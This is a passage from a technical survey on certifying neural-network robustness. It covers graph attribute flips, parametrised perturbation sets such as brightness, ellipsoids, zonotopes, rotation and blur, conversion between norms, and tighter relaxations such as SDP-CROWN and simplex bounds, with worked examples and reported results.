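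Zügner and Günnemann also apply the two-step selection to the hidden layers. A neuron in the first hidden layer is linear in the attributes, so the method weights each flip by the strength of the link and adds up the worst permitted flips. They prove that this gives the tightest possible range. For later layers, they use interval arithmetic, which no longer tracks the budgets.

To solve the problem efficiently, they let attributes take any value between 0 and 1 and replace the counts with sums of absolute changes. By the convex-hull fact, this doesn't change the minimum of a single linear bound. It can change the minimum when a linear program minimises over the whole relaxed network, although they claim it doesn't. For example, suppose there is one attribute x and the margin is ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.2. The margin is 0.3 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so both allowed inputs are safe,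 but it falls to −0.2 at x = 0.5. Their certificates remain sound because allowing fractional values only makes the attacker stronger.

The selected flips always form a real graph, so the method can run the exact network on it and sometimes prove that a node is not robust. For some nodes it can prove neither that they are robust nor that they are not. Zügner and Günnemann tested it on three citation networks and set q to 1% of the attributes, which is 5 out of 500 on PubMed. With ordinary training they could certify only a few nodes. Training on the bound improved robustness by up to a factor of four, with little loss of accuracy. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses the same pair of limits with polyhedral bounds. In its single-node version, the attacker may choose a new set of flips for each node, so an attacker who has to use one set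 for the whole graph may mislead fewer nodes.

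## Rotations, blur, ellipsoids and other sets described by parameters

Dimming the light in a scene or tilting the camera changes thousands of pixel values in a photograph, but one or two numbers, such as the rotation angle, determine all of the changes. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the resulting images also contains many images with unrelated pixel changes, so a proof for the ball covers far more inputs than the user needs.

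Suppose that the input depends on a vector of parameters z through a matrix M:

x = x₀ + Mz, with z in a set Z.

Substituting this into the linear bound gives

a·x + b = g(x₀) + a·(Mz) = g(x₀) + (Mᵀa)·z,

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. Entry j of Mᵀa is the amount by which g changes per unit of parameter j. The lower bound is therefore

lower = g(x₀) − h_Z(−Mᵀa).

The verifier needs a support function only for Z, which has one dimension per parameter instead of one per pixel.

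For a uniform brightness shift of at most 0.1, M is a single column of ones and z ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. In the running example, Mᵀa is 3 − 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the bound is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, ignoring the pixel range. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains all these images and gave a bound of only 0.05, because in its worst image pixels 1 and 3 are darker and pixels 2 and 4 are brighter. If the contrast can also change, multiplying every pixel by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, M gains x₀ as a second column. Its coefficient is a·x₀ = −0.3, which lowers the bound by another 0.03, to 0.52.

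A verifier can apply the rule without new code by placing x₀ + Mz in front of the network as a linear layer. The backward pass then ends at z, with coefficients Mᵀa. The hidden-layer bounds also become tighter, since they cover only images that the parameters can produce.

### Ellipsoids and weighted norms

Plain balls suit tables of data badly, because the columns have different scales and often vary together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give the example of a credit application, where the number of dependants is related to the applicant's age. They limit the change δ by ‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω describes the scales and correlations. If Ω is invertible, this set is the image of an ordinary ball under M = Ω⁻¹, so

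lower = g(x₀) − ε‖(Ω⁻¹)ᵀa‖q.

When Ω is diagonal, with weights ωᵢ, this is the closed form that Everett and colleagues use for balls with a different radius in each coordinate, here ε/ωᵢ. Setting a feature's row of M to zero keeps that feature fixed, whereas a zero weight in Ω would let it change without limit.

For p = 2 the set is an ellipsoid. A common choice is to limit the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The ℓ2 formula then gives a fall of

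ε√(aᵀΣa),

which is ε times the standard deviation of a·x for inputs with covariance Σ. Suppose the four pixels in the running example each have variance 1, and ε = 0.1. With no correlations the set is the ℓ2 ball and the bound is 0.3225. If pixels 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, aᵀΣa drops from 14.25 to 3.45, because their coefficients have opposite signs, and the bound rises to 0.514. A correlation of −0.9 makes the worst change easier to carry out and lowers the bound to about 0.20.

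Erdemir and colleagues derive their formula by extending Wong and Kolter's dual problem. Their theorem uses Ω⁻¹ where the linear-image rule gives its transpose. The two agree if Ω is symmetric, as every diagonal Ω is. Otherwise the printed formula can be unsound. For a = (1, 0) and an Ω⁻¹ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), an ℓ2 attacker can lower the bound by 1.41ε, but the printed formula subtracts only ε.

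They tested certification on a network that detects spammers from 31 numerical features of Twitter accounts. They trained one copy against attacks within a plain ball and another against attacks within an ellipsoid based on the covariance of legitimate accounts. The table shows the share of 1,000 spam accounts with a certificate at ε = 0.3.

| Set used in training | Certified on the ball | Certified on the ellipsoid |
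|---|---|---|
| Ball | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Ellipsoid | 43.0% | 81.3% |

Training on the ellipsoid raised the certified share by 8 percentage points on the ball and 1 on the ellipsoid. The two columns cover different inputs, but Erdemir and colleagues also take the higher numbers on the right as evidence of tighter bounds. For weighted norms, they scale the weights so that none exceeds 1. At equal ε, the weighted set therefore contains the whole ball and should be harder to certify. Yet the ball-trained network had certificates for 73% to 77% of accounts on the weighted sets, so ε probably did not mean the same thing in both tests.

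Better evidence for non-uniform sets comes from real attacks with EvadeML, a tool that alters malicious PDF files while trying to keep them working. A detector trained on the ellipsoid caught 92.9% of the altered files, compared with 87.4% for one trained on a ball and 11.1% for one trained ordinarily.

A verifier can also choose the radii itself. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) looks for a separate budget for each feature and finds certified regions with larger volume than uniform budgets allow. If g were valid on a large enough region, then in the largest box where it stays non-negative, each pixel could lower g by at most 0.7/4, so rᵢ = 0.7/(4|aᵢ|). The radii would be 0.058, 0.088, 0.175 and 0.35, and the volume would be 2.3 times that of the largest ℓ∞ ball, whose radius is 0.108.

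### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map. It consists of all points c + Gλ, where c is the centre and every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. Each column gⱼ of G, called a generator, contributes a line segment, and the zonotope is the sum of these segments. The linear-image rule gives

lower = a·c + b − Σⱼ|a·gⱼ|.

Zonotopes are convenient for combining different kinds of change. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) describes how to add two of them by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Suppose the image in the running example has a brightness shift of up to 0.1 and independent noise of up to 0.02 in each pixel. The shift can lower g by up to 0.15 and the noise by up to 0.02 × 6.5 = 0.13, so the bound is 0.42. The smallest box around this set lets every pixel move by 0.12, which lowers the bound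 to −0.08, so the proof fails. In general, the radii of that box are |M|r, where r holds the parameters' radii and |M| the absolute values of the entries of M. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) states this rule for any linear map of a box.

Limits on pixel values cut a zonotope with planes, and the resulting set is usually not a zonotope. *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2026) handles such cuts with constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints on λ. Since λ lies in a box, the Lagrangian dual for a constrained box can also bound g over these sets.

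Some verifiers also use zonotopes inside the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Girard with introducing them in 2005, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and Gehr and colleagues with applying them to neural networks in 2018. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. At an undecided ReLU, the verifier rescales the neuron's generators and adds a new one to cover the error. The formula above then gives the range of each neuron.

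No finite number of segments adds up to a round ℓ2 ball, so an ordinary zonotope has to replace the ball with something larger. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced multi-norm zonotopes to avoid this. Some of the parameters share one ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, and the others vary independently between −1 and 1. If A is the matrix for the shared budget, scaled to radius 1, the two falls add:

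lower = a·c + b − ‖Aᵀa‖q − ‖Gᵀa‖₁.

For an ℓ2 change of at most 0.1 plus a brightness shift of at most 0.1, the lower bound in the running example is 0.7 − 0.3775 − 0.15 = 0.1725. Replacing the ℓ2 ball with a box would lower it to −0.1.

Bonaert and colleagues built this into DeepT, a verifier for transformers, and reported average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. DeepT was also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. Checking every variant of the same texts one at a time would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

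### When the change is not linear

Rotation does not fit the rule. Each pixel of a rotated image takes its value from a point that usually lies between the original pixels, so the program interpolates between the nearest ones. As the angle grows, each pixel's value follows a curve, so the rotated images form a curve in the space of all images.

Even a brightness shift stops being linear once some pixels reach 0 or 1. Ignoring these limits was safe for balls but is not safe here, because the image leaves the line x₀ + Mz when a pixel is clipped to 0. If that pixel has a negative coefficient, g can fall below the value computed for the line.

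Testing a network at many rotation angles doesn't prove that it is correct at the angles between them. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, note that a network may be correct at 30° and at 30.00009° and still fail in between. (Shifts by a whole number of pixels are few enough to check by running the network on each one.) Their method, Semantify-NN, expresses the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. For example, ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) clips a value v to the pixel range [0, 1]. The angle or brightness becomes the network's input, and the verifier relaxes the new layers in the same way as the original ones.

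Changes of hue, saturation and lightness each need only one extra ReLU layer. The table compares the extra layers with a box that gives each pixel its own range, using a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. The numbers are the average largest certified changes, except in the last column, which gives the smallest harmful change that a grid search found.

| Change | Box | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Attack |
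|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale of 0 to 6) | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The box allows thousands of independent changes, but the real attacker controls only one number. For saturation and lightness, splitting the range of that number brought the certified change to within about 10% of the change the attack found, so a better method could improve the result only slightly.

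The extra layers lose precision because the verifier relaxes each small operation on its own. Suppose a row of pixels all have the value 0.5, and the picture slides sideways by s, between −1 and 1 pixel. Interpolation gives the middle pixel the value

0.5 × ReLU(−s) + 0.5 × (1 − |s|) + 0.5 × ReLU(s),

with one term for each of three neighbours. This is always 0.5. But at s = 0, no straight line that stays below ReLU(−s), ReLU(s) or 1 − |s| over the whole range can be above zero, so the sum of the three lower lines is at most zero there. The verifier has to treat a pixel that never changes as one that might turn black. If it splits the range at s = 0, every term is linear on each half, and the error disappears.

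Rotation involves many more such operations. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Semantify-NN without splitting certified rotations up to 0.627° on average. Splitting finely enough to fix this would have taken around 40,000 parts, so Mohapatra and colleagues let many parts share one set of coefficient vectors. For each neuron, the verifier concretizes over every part separately and merges the results into one range. With 10 parts, the average certified angle rose to 2.515°.

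The convex-hull fact limits how widely relaxations can be shared, since the hull of a wide range of rotations can contain images from a different class. Sharing relaxations only among the 100 parts of each 0.5° interval raised the average certified rotation to 46.24°, against 51.42° for the grid attack. The gap was larger for a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, at 10.65° against 30.81°.

### Bounding each pixel directly

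Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid relaxing the individual operations. Their system, DeepG, treats each pixel's value as a single function of the angle θ and encloses it between two lines. For the row of equal pixels, both lines would be the constant 0.5. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG finds a lower line:

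1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles. Linear programming then finds the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. It bounds how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with θ. This bound is a Lipschitz constant L.
3. It divides the range into small parts and measures the gap in the middle of each. Within a part of width w, the gap cannot be smaller than the measured value minus Lw/2. If the smallest such number is negative, DeepG lowers the line by that amount.

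The last step makes the line valid between the samples. To concretize g, the verifier replaces each pixel with one of its lines, chosen by the sign of the pixel's coefficient, as it does for a ReLU. The result is a linear function of θ alone, so its minimum is at one end of θ's range.

This minimum is exact for the set between the lines, but that set is larger than the curve. Suppose two pixels both have the value θ² for θ between 0 and 1, and the linear bound is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. The bound equals 0.1 at every angle because the pixels are always equal. The closest parallel lines that enclose θ² are θ − 0.25 and θ. Replacing x₁ with the lower line and x₂ with the upper one gives −0.15, so the proof fails because the lines allow the two pixels to differ.

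Splitting the parameter's range in half reduces the distance between the lines from 0.25 to 0.0625, because halving the range cuts this distance to a quarter for a smooth curve. The bound is then 0.0375 on each half, so the proof succeeds. With a box that gives each pixel a separate range, the same proof would require splitting the parameter's range into 20 equal parts, because each pixel's range shrinks only in proportion to the size of the part. Splitting is practical here because there is only one parameter, whereas halving every side of a box over 3,072 pixel values would produce 2³⁰⁷² smaller boxes.

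A verifier could avoid this loss in the final concretization by bounding the weighted sum x₁ − x₂ directly as a function of θ. But each hidden neuron has its own weights, so the verifier would have to repeat the sampling and correction for every neuron. DeepG computes the lines for each pixel once and uses them for the whole network.

Cohen and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30° in either direction on 100 MNIST digits, of which the network classified 98 correctly. DeepG certified 86 images with intervals of 6° and all 98 with intervals of 1°, which took 211 seconds per image. Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues' own version, certified the same images in 0.40 seconds. It replaces the linear program with a direct formula, based on a proof that the best line must touch at least one sample, and checks all the small parts at once. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on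 a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU.

Finer splitting does not always make up for loose bounds. The tool FGV relaxes the individual operations and uses IBP, which makes each interval very fast to check. On a CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10°, the share of images it certified stopped rising at 23%, even with intervals of only two millionths of a degree. Super-DeepG certified 65% with intervals of 1°. But on an MNIST network trained for FGV's bounds, both tools certified about 94% of images, and FGV was around 85 times as fast. Training can evidently adapt a network to loose bounds for rotations, as it did for word substitutions.

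Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, against rotations of up to 5°. Their network had no special training for rotation. FGV ran out of memory at the finest interval they tried.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses a second neural network, which is piecewise linear, to generate the transformed images. Its pixel ranges for rotated and shifted digits were around 40% narrower than DeepG's. But the guarantee applies to the images the generator produces, so it covers true rotations only if the generator reproduces them accurately.

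### Blur and related changes

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which looks at least as complicated as rotation, but it is linear in the strength of the blur. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make use of this. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and the grid of weights is called a kernel. They let the kernel change gradually from one that leaves the image alone, at z = 0, to the full blur, at z = 1. For a small diagonal motion blur, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and two diagonal neighbours each have weight z/3. A pixel of value 0.9 with diagonal neighbours 0.3 and 0.6 becomes

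0.9(1 − 2z/3) + (0.3 + 0.6)z/3 = 0.9 − 0.3z.

Every pixel is linear in z, so the blurred images form a line segment and the linear-image rule is exact. To find M, the program applies the kernel of z-coefficients to the clean image once. Sharpening works the same way with a different kernel.

They tested the method on 50 images with a ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 11.7 million parameters. With a 3×3 kernel, they verified 32 images for uniform blur and 46 for sharpening, at every strength up to the maximum. With a 9×9 kernel, they verified 10 and 40. For every other image, the verifier found a blurred or sharpened version that the network misclassified. Leaving no case undecided is unusual for a network of that size, and was possible because the verifier had only one parameter to split.

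The results also depended on the direction of motion blur. With the same 9×9 kernel at full strength, Brückner and Lomuscio verified 36 of 45 test cases on small MNIST networks for one direction and 13 for another.

Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with an earlier one by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood. The earlier method verified no images on any of four benchmarks. In most cases the verifier found a counterexample, but it may not correspond to any real blur, because the box of allowed pixel values includes images that no single kernel can produce. A successful proof with the earlier method would have covered every kernel of the neighbourhood's size with non-negative weights that sum to 1, while Brückner and Lomuscio need a separate proof for each type of blur.

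*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) returns to a more general approach with its tool VeriDou, which covers a continuous range of kernels and can combine blur with independent noise in each pixel. In its tests with several directions of motion blur, 156 to 185 cases were safe against blur alone and 53 to 126 against blur and noise together. For a blur of one fixed type with small noise in each pixel, the combined set is a zonotope with one generator for the blur and one for each pixel's noise, so the falls in g from each generator add up.

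The same rule applies to changes in the strengths of an image's frequencies, the regular patterns of light and dark that add up to the image, because each pixel is a linear function of those strengths. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) develops verification and certified training for such changes.

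## How the shape of the set changes tightness

If a verifier doesn't support the set a user cares about, it can prove the property on a supported set that contains it, such as a ball in another norm, but the bounds will be looser. The shape also matters inside the network, because most verifiers replace the set of possible hidden values with a box.

### Converting between norms

For a change δ with n coordinates,

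‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n‖δ‖∞, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n‖δ‖₂, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ n‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a perturbation are equal when only one pixel changes. They differ most when all n pixels change by the same amount, which makes the ℓ2 norm √n times the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm n times the ℓ∞ norm.

A proof for the ℓ∞ ball of radius r also covers the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of radius r. A proof for the ℓ2 ball of radius r covers the ℓ1 ball of radius r, but only the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√n. A proof for the ℓ1 ball of radius r covers only the ℓ2 ball of radius r/√n and the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/n.

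Zhang and colleagues measured CROWN's average certified radius in all three norms on the same networks, so the measured radii can be compared with converted ones. The table lists both for an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √n is 28. The diagonal entries are the measured radii, and the others are calculated from them by converting between norms.

| Proof for | Radius covered in ℓ1 | In ℓ2 | In ℓ∞ |
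|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 1.882 | 0.067 | 0.0024 |
| ℓ2 ball | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.0081 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 0.00997 | 0.00997 | 0.00997 |

Converting an ℓ∞ proof to ℓ2 gives a radius 23 times smaller than a direct ℓ2 proof does, while converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ loses only 18%. So a tool that handles only ℓ2 balls can still give a useful answer about ℓ∞ attacks, but one that handles only ℓ∞ balls is of little use for ℓ2 attacks.

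This asymmetry comes from the coefficient vector. For a fixed linear bound, the certified radius is g(x₀)/‖a‖q, so the ℓ2 radius is ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂ times the ℓ∞ radius. This ratio ranges from 1, when a has a single non-zero entry, to √n, when all entries have the same absolute value. In the running example, it is 6.5/3.775 ≈ 1.72, and the maximum is 2.

A rough model treats the coefficients as independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero. Their average absolute value is then √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, and the ratio is about √(2n/π). For MNIST this gives 22.3, and the measured ratio is 22.9. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons and 3,072 inputs, it gives 44.2, and the measured ratio is 44.4. Under this model, the loss from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is 1 − √(2/π), or about 20%, for any number of pixels.

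The same assumption predicts the ratio between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii, which is ‖a‖₂/‖a‖∞. The largest of 784 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, so the ratio should be about 28/3.4 ≈ 8.3. The measured value is also 8.3. For the CIFAR-10 network, the predicted ratio is about 15 and the measured ratio is 14.6.

Such close agreement is partly luck, because CROWN computes a different coefficient vector a for each norm and these are ratios of averages over many images. In the same experiments, MNIST networks with two and three layers had ℓ2-to-ℓ∞ ratios of 20.4 and 19.7, while two other CIFAR-10 networks had 44.9 and 46.0. All of these are fully connected networks from 2018. Convolutional layers would not necessarily change the ratio, since it depends on the sizes of the coefficients and not on their arrangement. Robust training might lower it, because the ℓ1 penalty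 that ℓ∞ training puts on a should concentrate the coefficients on fewer pixels.

Croce and Hein list typical budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. With Gaussian coefficients on CIFAR-10 images, and ignoring the pixel range, these budgets lower a linear bound by about 0.8‖a‖₂, 0.5‖a‖₂ and 1.4‖a‖₂ respectively. In concretization alone, the ℓ∞ budget lowers the bound nearly three times as much as the ℓ2 budget, so a lower certified accuracy for ℓ∞ at these budgets does not mean that the method handles ℓ∞ less well.

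Sets with almost the same volume can give bounds of different tightness, so comparing volumes can't replace comparing norms of a. For an attacker who may change at most t pixels, the convex hull that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe is an ℓ1-like ball cut by a box. In high dimensions, the ball without the cut has almost the same volume, but it gives looser bounds, because its worst point spends the whole allowance on the most harmful pixel and so counts that pixel's contribution t times.

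### What separate ranges lose

The shape of the set also affects tightness in the hidden layers, where most verifiers keep only a range for each neuron. Take two neurons, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let x vary over the unit ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball around zero. Their sum is 2x₁, which has a maximum of 2 in all three balls. But each neuron alone can reach 2 in the ℓ∞ ball, √2 in the ℓ2 ball and 1 in the ℓ1 ball. Adding the separate maxima therefore gives 4, 2√2 and 2, which is too large by a factor of 2 for ℓ∞ and √2 for ℓ2, and exact for ℓ1.

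In this example the weights rotate the input plane by 45° and stretch it. The ℓ1 ball, a diamond, becomes an upright square, which a pair of ranges describes exactly. The ℓ∞ ball, a square, becomes a diamond that fills only half of its box. With the weights z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, the factors are instead 1 for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ1. The factor for the ℓ2 ball is √2 in both cases, because a rotated disc is still a disc and doesn't fill its box. With n neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the ℓ2 factor grows to √n.

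Backward substitution removes this loss as long as the network is linear. The verifier rewrites z₁ + z₂ as 2x₁ before it concretizes, and gets a maximum of 2 for every ball. ReLUs bring part of the loss back, because their bounding lines depend on the ranges of their inputs. To bound ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) from above in the ℓ2 case, the verifier uses the line 0.5z + 0.707 for each ReLU, since both inputs range from −1.414 to 1.414. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 1.414, whose maximum is 2.414. The table shows the results for all three balls.

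| Ball | Adding separate ranges | Substituting back | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The final concretization is exact in every row. The remaining error comes from lines that must hold over the whole box of ranges, including corners such as z₁ = z₂ = 1.414 that no input in the ball reaches. α-CROWN cannot fix this error because it tunes only the lower lines, and this bound uses the upper ones.

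### How loose the bounds are in each norm

These examples do not establish which norm gives the loosest bounds in a real network. Zhang and colleagues also reported two other radii that help to judge this. One is a simple certificate based on Lipschitz constants, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can lengthen a change. The other is the distance to the nearest successful attack they found. The true radius lies between CROWN's radius and that distance. The table covers the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the previous comparison.

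| Network and norm | Lipschitz product | CROWN | Nearest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.00001 | 0.00997 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.177 | 0.228 | 1.892 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 0.0018 | 1.882 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | below 0.00001 | 0.00169 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.0003 | 0.075 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | below 0.00001 | 1.091 | 22.2 |

CROWN was not unusually loose for ℓ2 when compared with the attacks. On MNIST, the distance to the nearest adversarial example found was 13 times the certified radius for ℓ∞, 8 times for ℓ2 and 9 times for ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, it was 13 times for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and 20 times for ℓ1. Part of each gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might have found a closer example.

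ℓ2 does stand out when CROWN is compared with the Lipschitz product, a crude method that reached 78% of CROWN's ℓ2 radius on MNIST but was useless in the other two norms. The Lipschitz product tracks only the length of a change, so it never has to enclose a ball in a box. On CIFAR-10 it was useless for ℓ2 too, because a product over seven layers assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can.

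The best method for one norm is not always the best for another. On a two-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient instead of substituting linear bounds, certified an average ℓ1 radius of 5.10, compared with 4.18 for CROWN. For ℓ∞, CROWN certified the larger average radius, 0.034 compared with 0.025. On networks with three or more layers, CROWN certified larger average radii in every norm.

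*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much larger weakness in the ℓ2 case, on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN verified 2.5% of images. β-CROWN and BICCOS, stronger related methods that add branch-and-bound, verified 5% and 6% and took up to 289 seconds per image. The Lipschitz product verified 47.5% almost instantly.

The Lipschitz product works well on that network. Chiu and colleagues' 2026 paper on affine images notes that success against ℓ2 attacks had so far depended on networks with regularized Lipschitz constants, where even the plain product is informative. The 2025 result therefore shows that CROWN-style bounds can fail badly on a network that is easy to verify by other means, but not that the Lipschitz product is better for ℓ2 in general. The 2018 results on CIFAR-10 are evidence against that broader claim.

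### Lines that fit a ball

*SDP-CROWN* keeps the backward pass but draws lines that need to hold only over a ball. In the two-neuron example, z₁ and z₂ together lie in a disc of radius √2. Keep the slope of 0.5 for both upper lines and ask how far above zero their sum must start. The answer is the largest value of

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 0.5(z₁ + z₂) = 0.5(|z₁| + |z₂|).

The largest value is 1.414 over the square of ranges but only 1 over the disc, where it occurs at z₁ = z₂ = 1. The upper bound becomes x₁ + 1, whose maximum over the ℓ2 ball is 2, so the error disappears. With n neurons that share a ball of radius r, the constant shrinks from nr/2 to √n·r/2, so the new bound can improve on the old one by a factor of √n.

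Chiu and colleagues prove a general version of this step. Suppose z lies within distance ρ of a centre ẑ, and the verifier wants a lower bound g·z + h on c·ReLU(z) with a given slope vector g. Then any λ > 0 gives a valid constant:

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

In the example, the upper bound becomes a lower bound on −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Then c = (−1, −1), g = (−0.5, −0.5), ẑ = 0 and ρ² = 2, so φ = (−0.5, −0.5). Setting λ = 0.5 gives h = −1, as before. λ is a multiplier on the squared-radius constraint, like the one for a clipped ℓ2 ball. The method adds one such multiplier per layer and tunes it along with the slopes. The formula comes from semidefinite programming, which normally becomes too slow beyond about 10,000 neurons.

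On the large CIFAR-10 network, this raised verified accuracy from 2.5% with α-CROWN to 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. Both methods end with the same dual-norm formula, so the gain comes from the bounds on the hidden layers.

The disc in the example was exact because the two weight vectors were perpendicular and equally long. Usually a layer turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. *SDP-CROWN* encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, which can be far too large when the tilted ellipsoid is thin. Suppose z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 0.9x₂, with x in the unit ℓ2 ball. The two neurons differ by at most 0.1. Their separate ranges allow a difference of up to 2.76, and the axis-aligned ellipse that *SDP-CROWN* would use allows almost exactly the same difference.

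Chiu and colleagues call this geometric loss, which occurs when the verifier replaces the set of hidden values with a larger one. They call it functional loss when the linear bound is not the best one for the set the verifier uses. Within a layer, α-CROWN has only geometric loss, because its lines are the best possible over a box. *SDP-CROWN* has both, because it reuses slopes that suit a box and adjusts only the constant.

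Their 2026 method reduces both losses. It describes the values entering a layer's ReLUs as a linear image of the set from the layer before, which keeps the tilt of the ellipsoid, and it tunes the slopes as well as the constants. For an ℓ2 ball, this description is exact in the first layer, but errors carry over from each layer to the next. The natural way to impose the new constraint would require large dense matrices, so the method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, which makes the bounds somewhat looser but keeps them valid. The method beat earlier ones on five small image classifiers without Lipschitz regularization, and adding branch-and-bound widened the gain in verified accuracy to between 27% and 63.5%.

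### Lines that fit a simplex

The ℓ1 ball has few corners, which allows a simpler construction. In *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (2021), Singh, Kumar and colleagues start from the simplex, the set of all x with non-negative entries that sum to at most 1. Its corners are the origin and the n points where one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. An ℓ1 ball is a linear image of a simplex with two coordinates per pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening. At each corner other than the origin, the whole allowed change goes to one pixel in one direction.

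The "convex barrier" in the title refers to a result from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). The paper brought the existing verifiers based on linear programming into one framework and showed that even the best relaxation in that framework did not give tight bounds in any of the cases it covered. These methods relax each activation function over its range, without accounting for how the inputs produce that range. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this limit by relaxing a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together, over a box of inputs. Describing this joint relaxation exactly can require exponentially many inequalities.

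For a simplex, one new upper bound is enough. If y = ReLU(w·x + b), then

y ≤ ReLU(b) + Σ xᵢ(ReLU(wᵢ + b) − ReLU(b)).

The right-hand side is the linear function that equals the neuron's output at every corner. ReLU is convex, so between the corners the output stays at or below this function. This upper bound and the neuron's lower limit together describe the convex hull of all possible input-output pairs, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter.

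Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with w = (2, 1) and b = −1.25. The neuron is 0 at the origin, 0.75 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so the new upper bound is 0.75x₁. The usual line over the range from −1.25 to 0.75 gives 0.75x₁ + 0.375x₂, which is too high by 0.375 at (0, 1). At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), the neuron's true value is 0.25, the new bound gives 0.375 and the usual line gives 0.5625. The exact description for the unit square gives 0.875 there, because it must also hold at (1, 1), where the neuron reaches 1.75.

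Later layers need a simplex too. The sum of a layer's ReLU outputs is a convex function of the layer's input, so it is largest at a corner of the input simplex. The verifier evaluates the sum at each corner and divides the outputs by the largest value. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the scaled outputs lie in a simplex again. Unlike a separate range for each neuron, this simplex limits how many neurons can be large at the same time. During the backward pass, the method takes a weighted average of the usual upper line and the new one for each neuron, and tunes those averaging weights by gradient steps.

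The table shows verified accuracy for ℓ1 balls, with ε = 0.35 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained against ℓ1 attacks. All the methods used the same hidden ranges, so the results differ only because of how each method relaxed and solved the rest of the problem.

| Network | Usual lines | Box-based hull | Simplex lines | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wide | 31.0% | 43.0% | 44.6% | 98.2% |
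| CIFAR-10, base | 33.6% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 17.9% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 77.0% |
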